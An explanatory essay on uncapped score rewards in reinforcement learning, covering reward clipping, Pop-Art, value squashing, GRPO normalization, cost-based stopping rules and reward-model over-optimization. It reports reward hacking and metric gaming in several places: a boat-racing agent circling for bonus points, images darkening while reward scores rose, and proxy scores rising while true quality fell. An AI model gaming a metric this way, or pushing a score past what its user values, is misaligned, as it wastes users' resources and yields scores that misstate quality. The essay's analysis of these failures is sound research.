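# Uncapped score rewards and whether they train agents that keep pushing a metric

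## Training an agent on a score

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward that grades what it did, and learns to act in ways that earn higher rewards. Designers often use a score reward, which they compute from a result they can measure directly, such as the points in a video game, the running time of a piece of code or the error of a statistical model. Some score rewards have a maximum, while others are uncapped, so a better result always earns more.

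An engineer speeding up a program will eventually decide that another one per cent is not worth a day's work. An agent trained on an uncapped reward may not have learned to make that judgement. It might keep raising its score long after the gains became too small to justify the effort, or after the score stopped measuring what anyone wanted. Four claims are easy to confuse here, though each can be true without the others: that the reward has no maximum, that the points never run out, that the task has no natural end, and that the agent doesn't stop.

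### Policies, rollouts and the update

The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions. In current systems it is a neural network that takes in the situation and gives a probability for each available action. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses the example of a thermostat that observes the room temperature and turns the heater on or off. It earns a reward of 1 at each step when the room is within two degrees of 70°F, and 0 otherwise. At first it switches the heater more or less at random, but after many attempts it learns to heat the room when it is cold.

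A rollout is one complete attempt, and the return is the total reward over a rollout. Many algorithms discount later rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1. This matters for tasks that never end, because the undiscounted sum could grow forever. With a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, the discounted sum cannot exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, however long the agent goes on. According to Lambert, developers usually set γ to 1 when they train language models on human feedback, which switches discounting off.

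Training alternates between collecting rollouts and updating the network. The update makes actions that led to high returns more probable and actions that led to low returns less probable, which is how *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains the policy gradient, the calculation underneath almost all methods of this family. One of the earliest versions, the REINFORCE algorithm of 1992, changes the network's parameters θ by

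Δθ = α (r − b) e

Here α is the step size, r is the reward, and e is the direction in which the parameters must move to make the chosen action more likely. The baseline b is typically the average reward of other rollouts. The difference r − b, called the advantage, is how much better this rollout did than that average. The update makes the behaviour more likely when the advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative. Subtracting such a baseline reduces the noise in the update without changing its expected direction.

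Suppose four rollouts write faster versions of the same program and earn 2, 3, 3 and 8. The average is 4, so the advantages are −2, −1, −1 and +4, and training reinforces whatever the last rollout did. Later, four new rollouts earn 8, 9, 9 and 14. The average is now 10, so a rollout that earns 8, previously the best score, has an advantage of −2. If the designer had instead given a reward of 1 for any result of at least 2 and 0 otherwise, all eight rollouts would have earned 1, every advantage would have been zero, and the update would have done nothing.

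The same method applies when the policy is a language model. In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on machine-learning-engineering tasks, in which an agent writes and runs code to train or speed up a model and receives a score for the result. A rollout alternates between the agent's code and the computer's output until the agent submits its work or reaches a step limit. The agent receives the reward only at the end, and the update credits it to all the agent's actions, including submitting. Training therefore affects the decision to stop much as it affects any other decision, at least in rollouts where the agent chooses to stop.

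### Continuous, uncapped, cumulative, open-ended

A reward is continuous if it can take many values, as opposed to only pass or fail. Continuous rewards are popular for engineering work because they reflect small improvements. *MLE-Dojo* (2025), a set of training environments for machine-learning agents, ranks a submission on the human leaderboard of a past contest and gives an agent at position p among N entries a reward of 1 − p/N. An agent that climbs from 30th to 10th out of 1,000 goes from 0.97 to 0.99. The reward is capped because it always lies between 0 and 1, and *MLE-Dojo* points out that this fixed range makes contests comparable.

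A reward is uncapped if its formula sets no maximum value. Whether a reward is capped can depend more on the designer's choice of formula than on the quantity being measured. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, trained a language model on a problem in single-cell biology. Their reward was one divided by the mean squared error, which grows without limit as the error approaches zero. *Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement* (2025) also starts from an error, in a contest on predicting the properties of conducting materials, but rescales it so that an error of 1 earns nothing and an error of 0 earns the maximum. Both rewards give the agent the same reason to reduce error, but only the first is uncapped.

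A cumulative reward is one the agent can collect repeatedly within a single rollout. In Atari games, a common test bed for reinforcement learning, an agent's score for an episode is the undiscounted sum of its rewards. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) warns that in some games an agent can get stuck in a loop of small rewards and ignore what a human player would consider the point of the game. (A famous example is a boat-racing agent that circled for bonus points without finishing the race.) By contrast, an agent earns inverse runtime, one divided by the time a program takes, only once, for the finished program, and submitting the same program again earns nothing extra. A cumulative reward that is capped at each step can still have an unlimited return. The thermostat's reward is pass or fail at every step, but without discounting or a time limit its return has no maximum,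 because it earns 1 for every step the room is warm.

"Open-ended" describes the task more than the score, and means that no state counts as finished. *FrontierCS* (2025), a benchmark of computer-science problems, deliberately includes only problems with no known practical optimum. One example is packing shapes as densely as possible. The score is capped because density cannot exceed 1, but nobody knows the best packing, so there is always a possible reason to try again. *INFERENCEBENCH* (2026), in which agents try to speed up a server that runs a language model, uses "open-ended" differently, mainly to mean that agents may use any method.

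### Where common rewards fall

| Reward | Continuous | Uncapped | Cumulative | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari points | Yes | In some games | Yes | In some games |
| Inverse runtime | Yes | On paper | No | Yes |
| Inverse error | Yes | On paper | No | Until the error is zero |
| Accuracy | Yes | No, 1 is the maximum | No | Until accuracy is 1 |
| Medal tiers | No, a few steps | No, gold is the maximum | No | No |
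| Pass or fail | No | No | No | No |

Atari gets two hedged entries because its games differ so much. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) lists scores from −21 to 21 for Pong and from 0 to 999,900 for Chopper Command. The 999,900 maximum looks like the limit of a score counter, though the score is effectively uncapped for an agent that never gets near it.

Accuracy has a cap, but how much the cap matters depends on the task. *MLZero* (2025) lists the scores that earned medals in a set of past contests on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions. In a contest on spotting cacti in aerial photographs, gold, silver and bronze all required a perfect 1.0000, and the median entry scored 0.9991. An agent that reaches 1.0000 cannot improve its score. In a contest on diagnosing eye disease, the gold threshold was 0.9305. An agent at that level is still far from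 the cap, so within the range it can reach, its reward behaves like an uncapped one.

Medals turn a fine-grained score into steps. *MLE-bench* (2024), a benchmark built from Kaggle contests, awards them by comparing an agent with the human leaderboard. Gold means the top tenth of teams in small contests and roughly the top one per cent in contests with thousands of teams. Between two thresholds the reward is flat, so an agent that improves a great deal without crossing one gets no extra reward. *MLE-World* (2026) compared agents on 17 such contests. Twelve produced no gold medal, though the agents' percentile ranks still differed on tasks where nobody won a medal. Ranking the agents by golds instead of percentiles could even reverse their order. Zhou and colleagues still chose steps for training, and set the thresholds by running baseline methods of increasing sophistication. They were concerned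 that a single reward at the end of a long rollout gives the agent too little to learn from, and several milestones offer more signal than one pass mark. Pass-or-fail rewards are easy to obtain in software engineering, where unit tests (short programs that check whether code behaves correctly) run in seconds.

### Uncapped on paper, limited in practice

The formula for inverse runtime has no cap, but the score is still limited because no program runs in zero time. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used inverse runtime as the reward to train a model to write GPU kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on graphics chips. Their best kernel for one operation took 1,161 microseconds on Nvidia's H100 chip, against 1,371 for the best human entry. Expert reviewers judged the problem memory-bound, meaning that moving data in and out of memory took up most of the running time, so better arithmetic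 alone could bring only limited gains.

In mathematics the ceiling can be exact. One problem in the same work, which Paul Erdős posed in 1955, is to find the value of a certain constant. The reward was one divided by the upper bound the agent established, so a smaller upper bound earned a higher reward. The run lowered the record upper bound from 0.380924 to 0.380876. But mathematicians had already proved that the constant is larger than 0.379005, and no valid upper bound can be below the constant. The reward therefore could not rise more than about 0.5 per cent above its value at the record, so I would call it capped even though its formula has no cap.

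An uncapped formula can also give very little reward for the hardest improvements. Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe a kernel with a record runtime of 2,000 microseconds. Cutting that to 1,900 might take a breakthrough, but would raise the inverse runtime by only about 5 per cent.

A time limit is different because the designer sets it. In easy Atari games such as Atlantis and Enduro, the trained agent never dies, and its score grows roughly in proportion to the minutes of play. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) point out in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* that a 30-minute limit therefore yields six times the score of a 5-minute limit. Several well-known agents had almost identical scores on Atlantis, even though the points were uncapped, because they had all reached the same 30-minute limit.

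An agent's skill often limits its score before physics or time does. The main score in *INFERENCEBENCH* is the speedup over a fixed baseline, with no upper threshold. With a two-hour limit, the best of 15 agent configurations reached 8.08 times the baseline speed. A simple automated search over the settings of existing software reached 11.53 times in the same two hours, so a higher score was possible in the time the agents had.

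### The question

Does training on an uncapped score reward make an agent more likely to keep raising a score after further gains are no longer worth pursuing for the person who set the task? The natural baseline is an agent trained the same way but with a capped reward. The question is about the trained policy's tendency after training ends, when it no longer receives rewards.

The shape of the reward alone does not determine whether training produces an agent that keeps pushing a metric. An Atlantis agent that plays until the clock runs out never has to decide whether to stop, so its long play is weak evidence that it is generally reluctant to stop. Sometimes the persistence comes from the prompt and the surrounding software. The *INFERENCEBENCH* prompt told agents to keep improving until the budget expired, and the scaffold (the software that gives a language model tools and calls it repeatedly)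 kept restarting them so that they used the full two hours. Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran 50 training steps of 512 attempts on each problem, kept the single best solution, and did not use the policy afterwards. The persistence there came from the training loop, and an individual attempt could be quite modest.

How long an agent keeps working and how well it scores are separate quantities, so a high score does not show that an agent keeps pushing a metric. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models 26 long engineering tasks with continuous scores and no pass mark, so each agent had to judge for itself when the work was done. In 91 per cent of attempts, the agent ended the run with its own final submission. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest average score, 54.6 per cent, and used 86 per cent of the time allowed. GPT-6 Astra scored 44.2 per cent and used 95 per cent of the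 time. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored almost the same, 41.6 and 41.2 per cent, but Opus used 75 per cent of its time and Sol used 95 per cent.

Using 95 per cent of the time is not in itself a fault. All six models that Cole and colleagues ran at several time limits scored higher when they had more time, so much of the extra work was useful. Whether it was worth the computing bill depends on who was paying and what the result was for, which a benchmark score does not account for.

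## How learning algorithms rescale a score

An agent seldom learns from the raw score, because most training software clips it, compresses it, or divides it by a measure of its spread before updating the network. Engineers introduced these steps to keep training stable, but each one also changes how much the agent gains from improving its score further. As a result, an uncapped score can produce a limited learning signal, and a score with a very high cap can produce the same signal as an uncapped one.

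Rewards need rescaling because of the update formula Δθ = α (r − b) e. If every reward becomes 1,000 times larger, so does the change to the network, and a step size α that worked before is now far too large. This became a practical problem when researchers wanted one algorithm to learn all the Atari games with one step size. *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (Sullivan, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reports that high scores range from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball.

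### Clipping each reward

DQN (deep Q-network), DeepMind's early Atari agent, used the bluntest method. Its network estimates an action-value for each available action, meaning the discounted return the agent can expect if it takes that action now. The agent mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. Training moves each estimate towards a target

Y = r + γ max Q(next state)

which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, and left zeros alone. The researchers clipped rewards only during training and reported results in ordinary game points. Clipping let them use the same learning rate on several games, but they conceded that it could hurt performance, because the agent can no longer tell a large reward from a small one.

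Clipping limits the size of each reward but not the number of rewards, so the undiscounted return stays uncapped, as in the thermostat example. An agent that collects 10,000 rewards clipped to 1 each has a return of 10,000. Discounting does limit the clipped return, as Dann and Thangarajah (2021) point out in *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning*, but the agent still has no reason to stop while another positive reward is within reach, because collecting it would increase the return and ending the rollout would not.

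Clipping changes which rewards the agent pursues. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues explain in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) that an agent trained on clipped rewards optimizes how often it gets rewards instead of their sum. Pohlen, Piot and colleagues give the example of a bowling game with a single throw in *Observe and Look Further* (2018). After clipping, knocking down one pin gives the same reward as knocking down all ten, so any throw that hits a pin is optimal. Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues object to clipping in *Return-based Scaling* (2021) because it changes the original problem and can keep the agent from reaching the best behaviour.

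Clipping can make an endless loop more attractive. Suppose a game awards 10 points for a bonus that keeps reappearing and 1,000 points for reaching the finish. Ignoring discounting, an agent trained on raw points must collect 100 bonuses to match the reward for finishing. Clipping reduces both rewards to the same value, so a single bonus is enough.

Van Hasselt and colleagues observed how rescaling rewards changes an agent's behavior by training a DQN variant on 57 Atari games with clipped rewards, with raw rewards, and with raw rewards plus their own normalization method, Pop-Art. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost can earn up to 1,600 points, far more than eating a pellet, but clipping reduces both rewards to 1. The clipped agent showed no preference for ghosts, while the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt them and scored higher. In Time Pilot, the clipped agent scored higher in the long run by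 shooting at anything that moved. The Pop-Art agent quickly shot the mothership, which is worth many points and moves the game on to the next level. Van Hasselt and colleagues attributed this result partly to the discount factor of 0.99, which made both agents ignore rewards more than a dozen or so seconds away.

### Adaptive normalization

Pop-Art stands for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets". It leaves the reward alone and rescales the target Y that the network has to predict:

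Ỹ = (Y − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are running estimates of the targets' mean and standard deviation. Each new target updates them, with a small rate β:

μ ← (1 − β) μ + β Y

ν ← (1 − β) ν + β Y²

σ² = ν − μ²

If targets have averaged 50 with a standard deviation of 20, a target of 90 is normalized to 2. Once the agent improves and targets average 500 with a standard deviation of 200, a target of 900 becomes 2. As the agent's scores rise, the learning signal therefore stays about the same size. With β = 0.0001, the normalized target always lies between −100 and 100, however large the raw target.

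Changing μ and σ would by itself change all of the network's predictions. Pop-Art prevents this by adjusting the last layer's weights w and offset b at the same moment:

w_new = (σ / σ_new) w

b_new = (σ b + μ − μ_new) / σ_new

This correction leaves the predictions unchanged when they are converted back to game points. The agent still compares actions in game points, so Pop-Art does not cap the value of a higher score. On average, the Pop-Art agent performed slightly better than the clipped one. It did at least as well on 32 of the 57 games, with a median difference of 0.4 per cent and a mean difference of 34 per cent in scores normalized against human play.

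The shared scale causes trouble when one task has both small and large rewards. Dann and Thangarajah built a game called Ponglantis, which starts as Pong, where each point is worth 1, and switches to Atlantis, where rewards are about 1,000 times larger, once the player has scored 10 points. The Pop-Art agent made no meaningful progress beyond the Pong phase. This is likely because σ jumped as soon as the agent reached Atlantis, which made the rescaled Pong rewards too small for the agent to keep playing Pong well enough to reach Atlantis again. An uncapped reward can therefore hold an agent back when it must learn from small rewards to reach large ones.

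Subtracting the mean is safe here because Pop-Art subtracts it from the target and adds it back to the prediction. By contrast, Schaul and colleagues note that adding a constant to every reward forces the network to estimate how much time is left in the episode, which can dominate the learning problem. If the constant is positive and the agent can delay the end of the episode, it earns more reward by doing so.

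### Squashing the value

Pohlen and colleagues compress large action-values with the function

h(z) = sign(z) (√(|z| + 1) − 1) + εz, with ε = 0.01

A score of 100 becomes about 10 and a score of 10,000 becomes about 199, so a hundredfold increase in the score produces about a twentyfold increase in the squashed value. The linear term εz adds only 1 at the lower score but 100 at the higher one. Without it, the values would be about 9 and 99, an elevenfold increase.

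The squashing function h weakens the signal from further points but never removes it. One more point raises the squashed value by about 0.5 near a score of zero, about 0.06 at 100, and about 0.015 at 10,000. The linear term keeps the slope of h above 0.01 at any score, so h has no maximum.

The algorithm takes the network's squashed estimate for the next state, undoes the squashing, discounts the result, adds the raw reward and then squashes the total. If it squashed each reward separately, 100 rewards of one point would add up to 41 (ignoring the linear term) while a single reward of 100 points would count as 9, and the agent would favour many small rewards over one large one. Squashing the total instead keeps the ranking of actions intact. Pohlen and colleagues prove that the best policy stays the same in games without chance.

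The guarantee fails when outcomes depend on chance, because the algorithm averages squashed values. A sure 100 points has a squashed value of about 10, while an even chance of 210 points or nothing averages about 7.8. An agent that learned these values exactly would take the sure 100, even though the gamble is worth 105 points on average. Squashing can therefore make an agent more cautious about risking points it could safely get, but it doesn't remove the incentive to score more.

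With this squashing function and a discount factor of 0.999, Pohlen and colleagues' agent beat an average human player on 40 of 42 games, helped by expert demonstrations. Overall performance dropped significantly when they replaced the function with Pop-Art.

### What Atari agents use now

Squashing became the dominant way to train on unclipped Atari rewards. Dann and Thangarajah reported in 2021 that several large agents had adopted it, including Agent57, then the strongest. DreamerV3, an agent from 2023 that learns a model of its environment and plans with it, uses a logarithm, called symlog:

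symlog(x) = sign(x) ln(|x| + 1)

Symlog turns 100 into 4.6 and 10,000 into 9.2, so it compresses much harder than a square root, but it has no maximum either.

Clipping has survived alongside these methods, largely because it is simple and works. Sullivan and colleagues added DreamerV3's techniques to PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used policy-gradient method, and tested it on 57 Atari games. With raw rewards, the techniques recovered most, but not all, of the performance that PPO reached with clipping, and symlog accounted for most of the gain. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) still clips training rewards to −1, 0 and 1 and reports raw game scores. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) warns that an agent trained on clipped rewards cannot distinguish a reward of 1 from a reward of 1,000, though the two may come from very different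 situations in the game.

Published Atari scores are awkward evidence about uncapped rewards, because a score in the millions may come from an agent that only received rewards of 1, 0 and −1. Such a score can show how the agent responds to an unlimited supply of small rewards, but not how it responds to large ones.

### Normalization within a group of rollouts

Language models usually learn from a policy gradient, and a common way to compute the advantage is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for training a model on mathematics problems. The algorithm samples a group of answers to the same question, 64 in that work, and gives answer i the advantage

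A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

The subtraction is the same as in the advantage r − b. The division by the group's standard deviation is new. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that it is meant to make advantages comparable between prompts whose rewards have different ranges. DeepSeek later used the method at larger scale for its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

The table applies the formula to groups of four rollouts.

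| Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 1.118 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 1.00, 1.01, 1.02, 1.03 | 1.015 | 0.01118 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 2, 3, 3, 8 | 4 | 2.345 | −0.85, −0.43, −0.43, 1.71 |
| 2, 3, 3, 8,000 | 2,002 | 3,463 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, rollouts scoring 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03 get the same advantages as rollouts scoring 1, 2, 3 and 4. If the score is a speedup, the wide group might come from early in training, when some rollouts still find large improvements, and the narrow group from late in training, when rollouts improve by only hundredths. GRPO reinforces the best rollout equally strongly in both. Without the division, the best rollout's advantage would be 1.5 in the wide group and 0.015 in the narrow one, and the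 learning signal would fade as the gains became smaller.

Normalization affects the incentive to keep working. Suppose the rollouts that scored 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03 took one, two, three and four hours. Training then makes the four-hour approach more likely and the one-hour approach less likely, with advantages of 1.34 and −1.34. The formula has no term for the three extra hours it took to gain 0.03. A designer who cares about the hours has to subtract a time penalty from the reward before normalization.

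Small gains at the difficult end of a scale also get full credit. Yuksekgonul and colleagues described a hard cut from 2,000 to 1,900 microseconds. If one rollout in a group of four makes that cut and the others stay at 2,000, GRPO gives that rollout an advantage of 1.73.

In a group of four, GRPO gives a rollout an advantage of at most about 1.73. Raising the best score from 8 to 8,000 increases its advantage only from 1.71 to 1.73. GRPO therefore limits how much a single very high score can change the network, even though the reward is uncapped. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, the advantages depend only on the sign of the difference between the scores.

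Implementations differ in how they calculate the standard deviation. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) divides by the number of rollouts, as the table does. Dividing by one less gives advantages of about ±1.16 and ±0.39 for both the wide and the narrow group, so they still match. Most versions also add a small constant δ to the standard deviation, which *OR Else* (2026) says is to avoid dividing by zero. With δ = 0.0001, the best rollout in the narrow group still gets an advantage of 1.33. But if the four scores differed by only a millionth, the best rollout's advantage would fall to about 0.015. The constant therefore acts as a threshold below which score differences stop mattering, though few designers are likely to choose it for that reason.

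### Amplified noise

GRPO treats a gain of 0.01 the same whether it is a real improvement or a measurement error. If the timing of a program varies by one per cent from run to run, and all four rollouts submit equally fast programs, the one that happens to be timed fastest gets a full-sized advantage.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested this by removing the division. This improved both the quality and the diversity of the answers when the scores came from a reward model, a network that predicts human preferences and gives dense but noisy scores. It made little difference when rewards were sparse and free of noise. This suggests that an exactly computed score, such as the size of a packing, is safer to normalize than a noisy one, such as a timing or the error on a small test set.

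In image generation, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, attribute reward hacking to the same mechanism. Reward models tend to give similar images nearly identical scores, and dividing by a tiny standard deviation inflates the differences. During training, scores kept rising while the images became unnaturally dark. Wang and colleagues reduced the problem by using win rates instead, where an image's reward is the share of the other images in its group that it beats in pairwise comparisons. Their method also replaces the reward model and still divides by the standard deviation, so the result is weaker evidence against normalization than a test that only removed the division.

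Lowering a reward's weight may not reduce its effect on training. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) gave language-model agents a small extra reward at each step for prediction, and found that normalization cancelled the reward's weight. Advantages stayed between about 7 and 9 over a tenfold range of weights, and training collapsed at every setting.

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes a similar case with a recommender whose reward was the share of 40 people who had named a recommended item. In a group where only one list scored a hit, an item named by one person earned the same advantage as an item named by all 40. The paper calls this a worst case, since a version with this reward trained successfully once the researchers controlled list length.

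Normalization can also change what the agent learns to do. GRPO divides the scores in each group by a number that depends on which rollouts are in the group, and this biases the estimate of which behaviour is better. Pop-Art leaves the comparison between actions unchanged. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) trained models to predict the probability of random outcomes, and GRPO made them overconfident. Without the division, their predictions were well calibrated.

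Several alternatives to dividing by a group's standard deviation keep small differences small. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* leaves out the division. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* considers dividing by a standard deviation from the whole batch, so that small differences within a group are not inflated just because the group has little spread. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) sets a minimum for the standard deviation. DreamerV3 divides by the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns, but only when that range is greater than 1. With any of these methods, a late gain of 0.01 can count for less than an early gain of 1.

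### When the signal stops

Under GRPO the learning signal lasts as long as the rollouts in a group differ in score, and it vanishes when they all tie. With pass-or-fail rewards, ties come naturally. If a share p of the group passes, the formula reduces to

advantage of a pass = √((1 − p)/p)

advantage of a failure = −√(p/(1 − p))

With seven passes out of eight, each pass gets an advantage of 0.38 and the failure gets −2.65. With eight passes, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing more from a task it reliably solves. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) reports that as accuracy rose during training, most advantages shrank towards zero, while the few remaining failures received larger and larger penalties.

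A continuous score seldom produces exact ties, so a task can keep providing a signal long after the model has become good at it. A cap on the score matters only if the whole group can reach it. After rescaling, test accuracies of 0.930, 0.931, 0.932 and 0.933 give the same four advantages as speedups of 1, 2, 3 and 4, though accuracy cannot exceed 1 and the speedup formula has no maximum. A designer who adds a cap so that agents settle for "good enough" has to set it at a level that rollouts reach. Milestone rewards, like those of Zhou and colleagues, produce more ties because a whole group can fall between the same two thresholds.

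Even a capped reward can keep providing a training signal indefinitely. Win rates in *Pref-GRPO* cannot exceed 1, but as long as the comparison model ranks four images consistently, their win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. These give advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, whether the images are all terrible or all excellent.

The learning signal vanishes when a policy keeps submitting the same mediocre program, just as it does at a perfect score, so tied scores don't show that a result is good enough.

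### From raw score to reward in CURIO

Feng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CURIO*, train a language model on one open problem at a time, as Yuksekgonul and colleagues did, and add a bonus for exploring unfamiliar directions. They list how they turn each raw score r into the reward for training:

| Problem | Raw score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős's overlap problem | Upper bound on a constant, lower is better | 1/(10⁻⁸ + r) |
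| First autocorrelation problem | Upper bound, lower is better | 1/(10⁻⁸ + r) |
| Second autocorrelation problem | Ratio, higher is better | r |
| Third autocorrelation problem | Upper bound, lower is better | 3ℓ³, where ℓ falls in a straight line from 1 at r = 1.4557 to 0 at r = 3.2 |
| Packing 26 circles in a square | Sum of the radii, higher is better | r |
| Largest determinant of a 29 × 29 matrix of 1s and −1s | Determinant relative to a fixed reference, higher is better | r |
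| Single-cell denoising | Mean squared error, lower is better | 1/(10⁻⁸ + r) |

A program that breaks the rules of its problem earns 0. In the denoising task, a program also earns 0 unless a second measure of accuracy falls within a set range. The 10⁻⁸ in the inverse rewards caps them at 100 million, but no run on these problems comes close to that.

The third autocorrelation problem asks for a sequence of numbers that makes a certain ratio, r, as small as possible. Feng and colleagues cube the reward so that it changes fastest near the target of 1.4557. Lowering r from 3.2 to 2.0 adds about 0.98 to the reward, while lowering it from 2.0 to 1.5 adds another 1.8, though that drop is less than half as large. Squashing, by contrast, makes each further point worth less.

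How much the shape of the reward curve matters depends on how the algorithm uses the rewards. CURIO weights rollouts exponentially by reward, using the entropic objective from TTT-Discover (Yuksekgonul and colleagues), and tunes the strength of that weighting separately for each group of 64 rollouts. The tuning compensates if all rewards in a group are stretched by the same factor, so rollouts scoring 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03 would get the same treatment as rollouts scoring 1, 2, 3 and 4. The cube therefore matters mainly early in a run, when a single group spans a wide range of scores. Later, the scores in a group lie close together, where the curve is nearly straight, and the tuning cancels most of its effect. CURIO makes no update from a group in which every rollout earned the same reward.

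For the mathematical problems, the model still receives the raw score as text, because CURIO's prompt includes the previous program, the value it achieved and the remaining gap to the target. The training update, however, depends on how the rollouts compare with one another.

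## When pushing a metric has gone too far

Judging whether an agent should have stopped requires a standard, and there are three plausible ones:

- By the cost standard, an agent has gone too far when the next gain in the score costs more than it is worth to the person who set the task.
- By the quality standard, it has gone too far when the score stops tracking the quality it stands for.
- By the intent standard, it has gone too far when the person who set the task would have wanted it to stop.

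The cost standard sets the reasonable stopping point, and metric pushing means continuing to raise the score past it. The other two standards help judge what a gain is worth. If the score no longer tracks quality, another point is usually worth nothing, so it doesn't justify any more time or resources. And since few people say in advance how much a point is worth to them, what they would have wanted is often the best evidence of its value.

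### Weighing the next gain

Suppose an agent improves a program by running experiments. The first experiment adds 8 points, and each later one adds half as many as the one before, so the total approaches 16 but never reaches it. A point is worth $10 to the user, and an experiment costs $15.

| Experiment | Points added | Total points | Value of the gain | Value minus cost | Net benefit so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
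| 1 | 8 | 8 | $80 | $65 | $65 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 | $40 | $25 | $90 |
| 3 | 2 | 14 | $20 | $5 | $95 |
| 4 | 1 | 15 | $10 | −$5 | $90 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 15.5 | $5 | −$10 | $80 |

The user wants three experiments, which yield 14 of the possible 16 points. An agent rewarded only for the score never stops, because every experiment still raises it. After ten experiments the net benefit is only about $10, and the eleventh turns it into a loss.

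A cap at 12 points stops the agent after two experiments, which costs the user $5 of net benefit. A cap at 14 would be right, but only at these prices. If an experiment cost $5 instead, the user would want at least four, and the cap at 12 would cost them $20. A fixed cap can't account for how the reasonable stopping point changes with the price.

*TUMIX* (2025) writes the cost standard as a rule for a system in which several language-model agents refine their answers in rounds. The system should stop at the first round r where

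Δ_r ≤ λ · (cost of another round)

Here Δ_r is the expected gain in accuracy from another round, and λ converts cost into accuracy. In the example above, λ is 0.1 points per dollar, so the agent should stop once the expected gain from the next experiment is 1.5 points or less. In practice, *TUMIX* prompts a language model after each round to decide whether to stop. This gave nearly the same accuracy at 49 per cent of the inference cost.

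A real agent has to estimate Δ_r before running an experiment, whereas the user in the example already knows what the fourth experiment will add. *GainCtrl* (2026) trains a small statistical model to predict the remaining gain from the history of an agent's attempts. This generally reduced token use without lowering the quality of the best attempt, though the savings don't account for the resources used to run the environment.

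The rule also assumes that gains shrink steadily. If three experiments added 8, 1 and 6 points, the second would not be worth $15 alone, but the second and third together would bring $70 for $30. Gains in machine-learning work are often uneven like this. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) describes a 12-hour run in which the model Agents-A1 built a detector for whale calls. Its validation score rose from 0.58 to 0.9935, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, through a series of distinct breakthroughs. The developers chose this run to show off their model, so it is little evidence of how often long runs are worthwhile. It does show that a rule based only on the next experiment can end a run too soon.

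### When the score and the quality come apart

Over-optimization means raising a score so far that the quality it was meant to measure falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of people and called its score the gold reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its choices between pairs of answers, then optimized a language model against a proxy. The gold reward rose at first, then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

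They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the original model. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 for n = 1,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward followed

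R(d) = d (α − β d) for best-of-n

R(d) = d (α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

α controls the early rise and β the later decline. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the original model's quality at twice that distance. For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold reward is 0.75, 1, 0.75 and 0 at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to the original model's quality at about 2.7 times that distance.

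Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails for very small d, where its slope becomes infinite. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so quality held up for longer. More training data also helped, though below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance.

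One test question asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Ranked by proxy score, the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole, and its gold score was slightly higher than the sponge's. The curves are smooth only when scores are averaged over many questions, and the gold model is not a perfect judge either.

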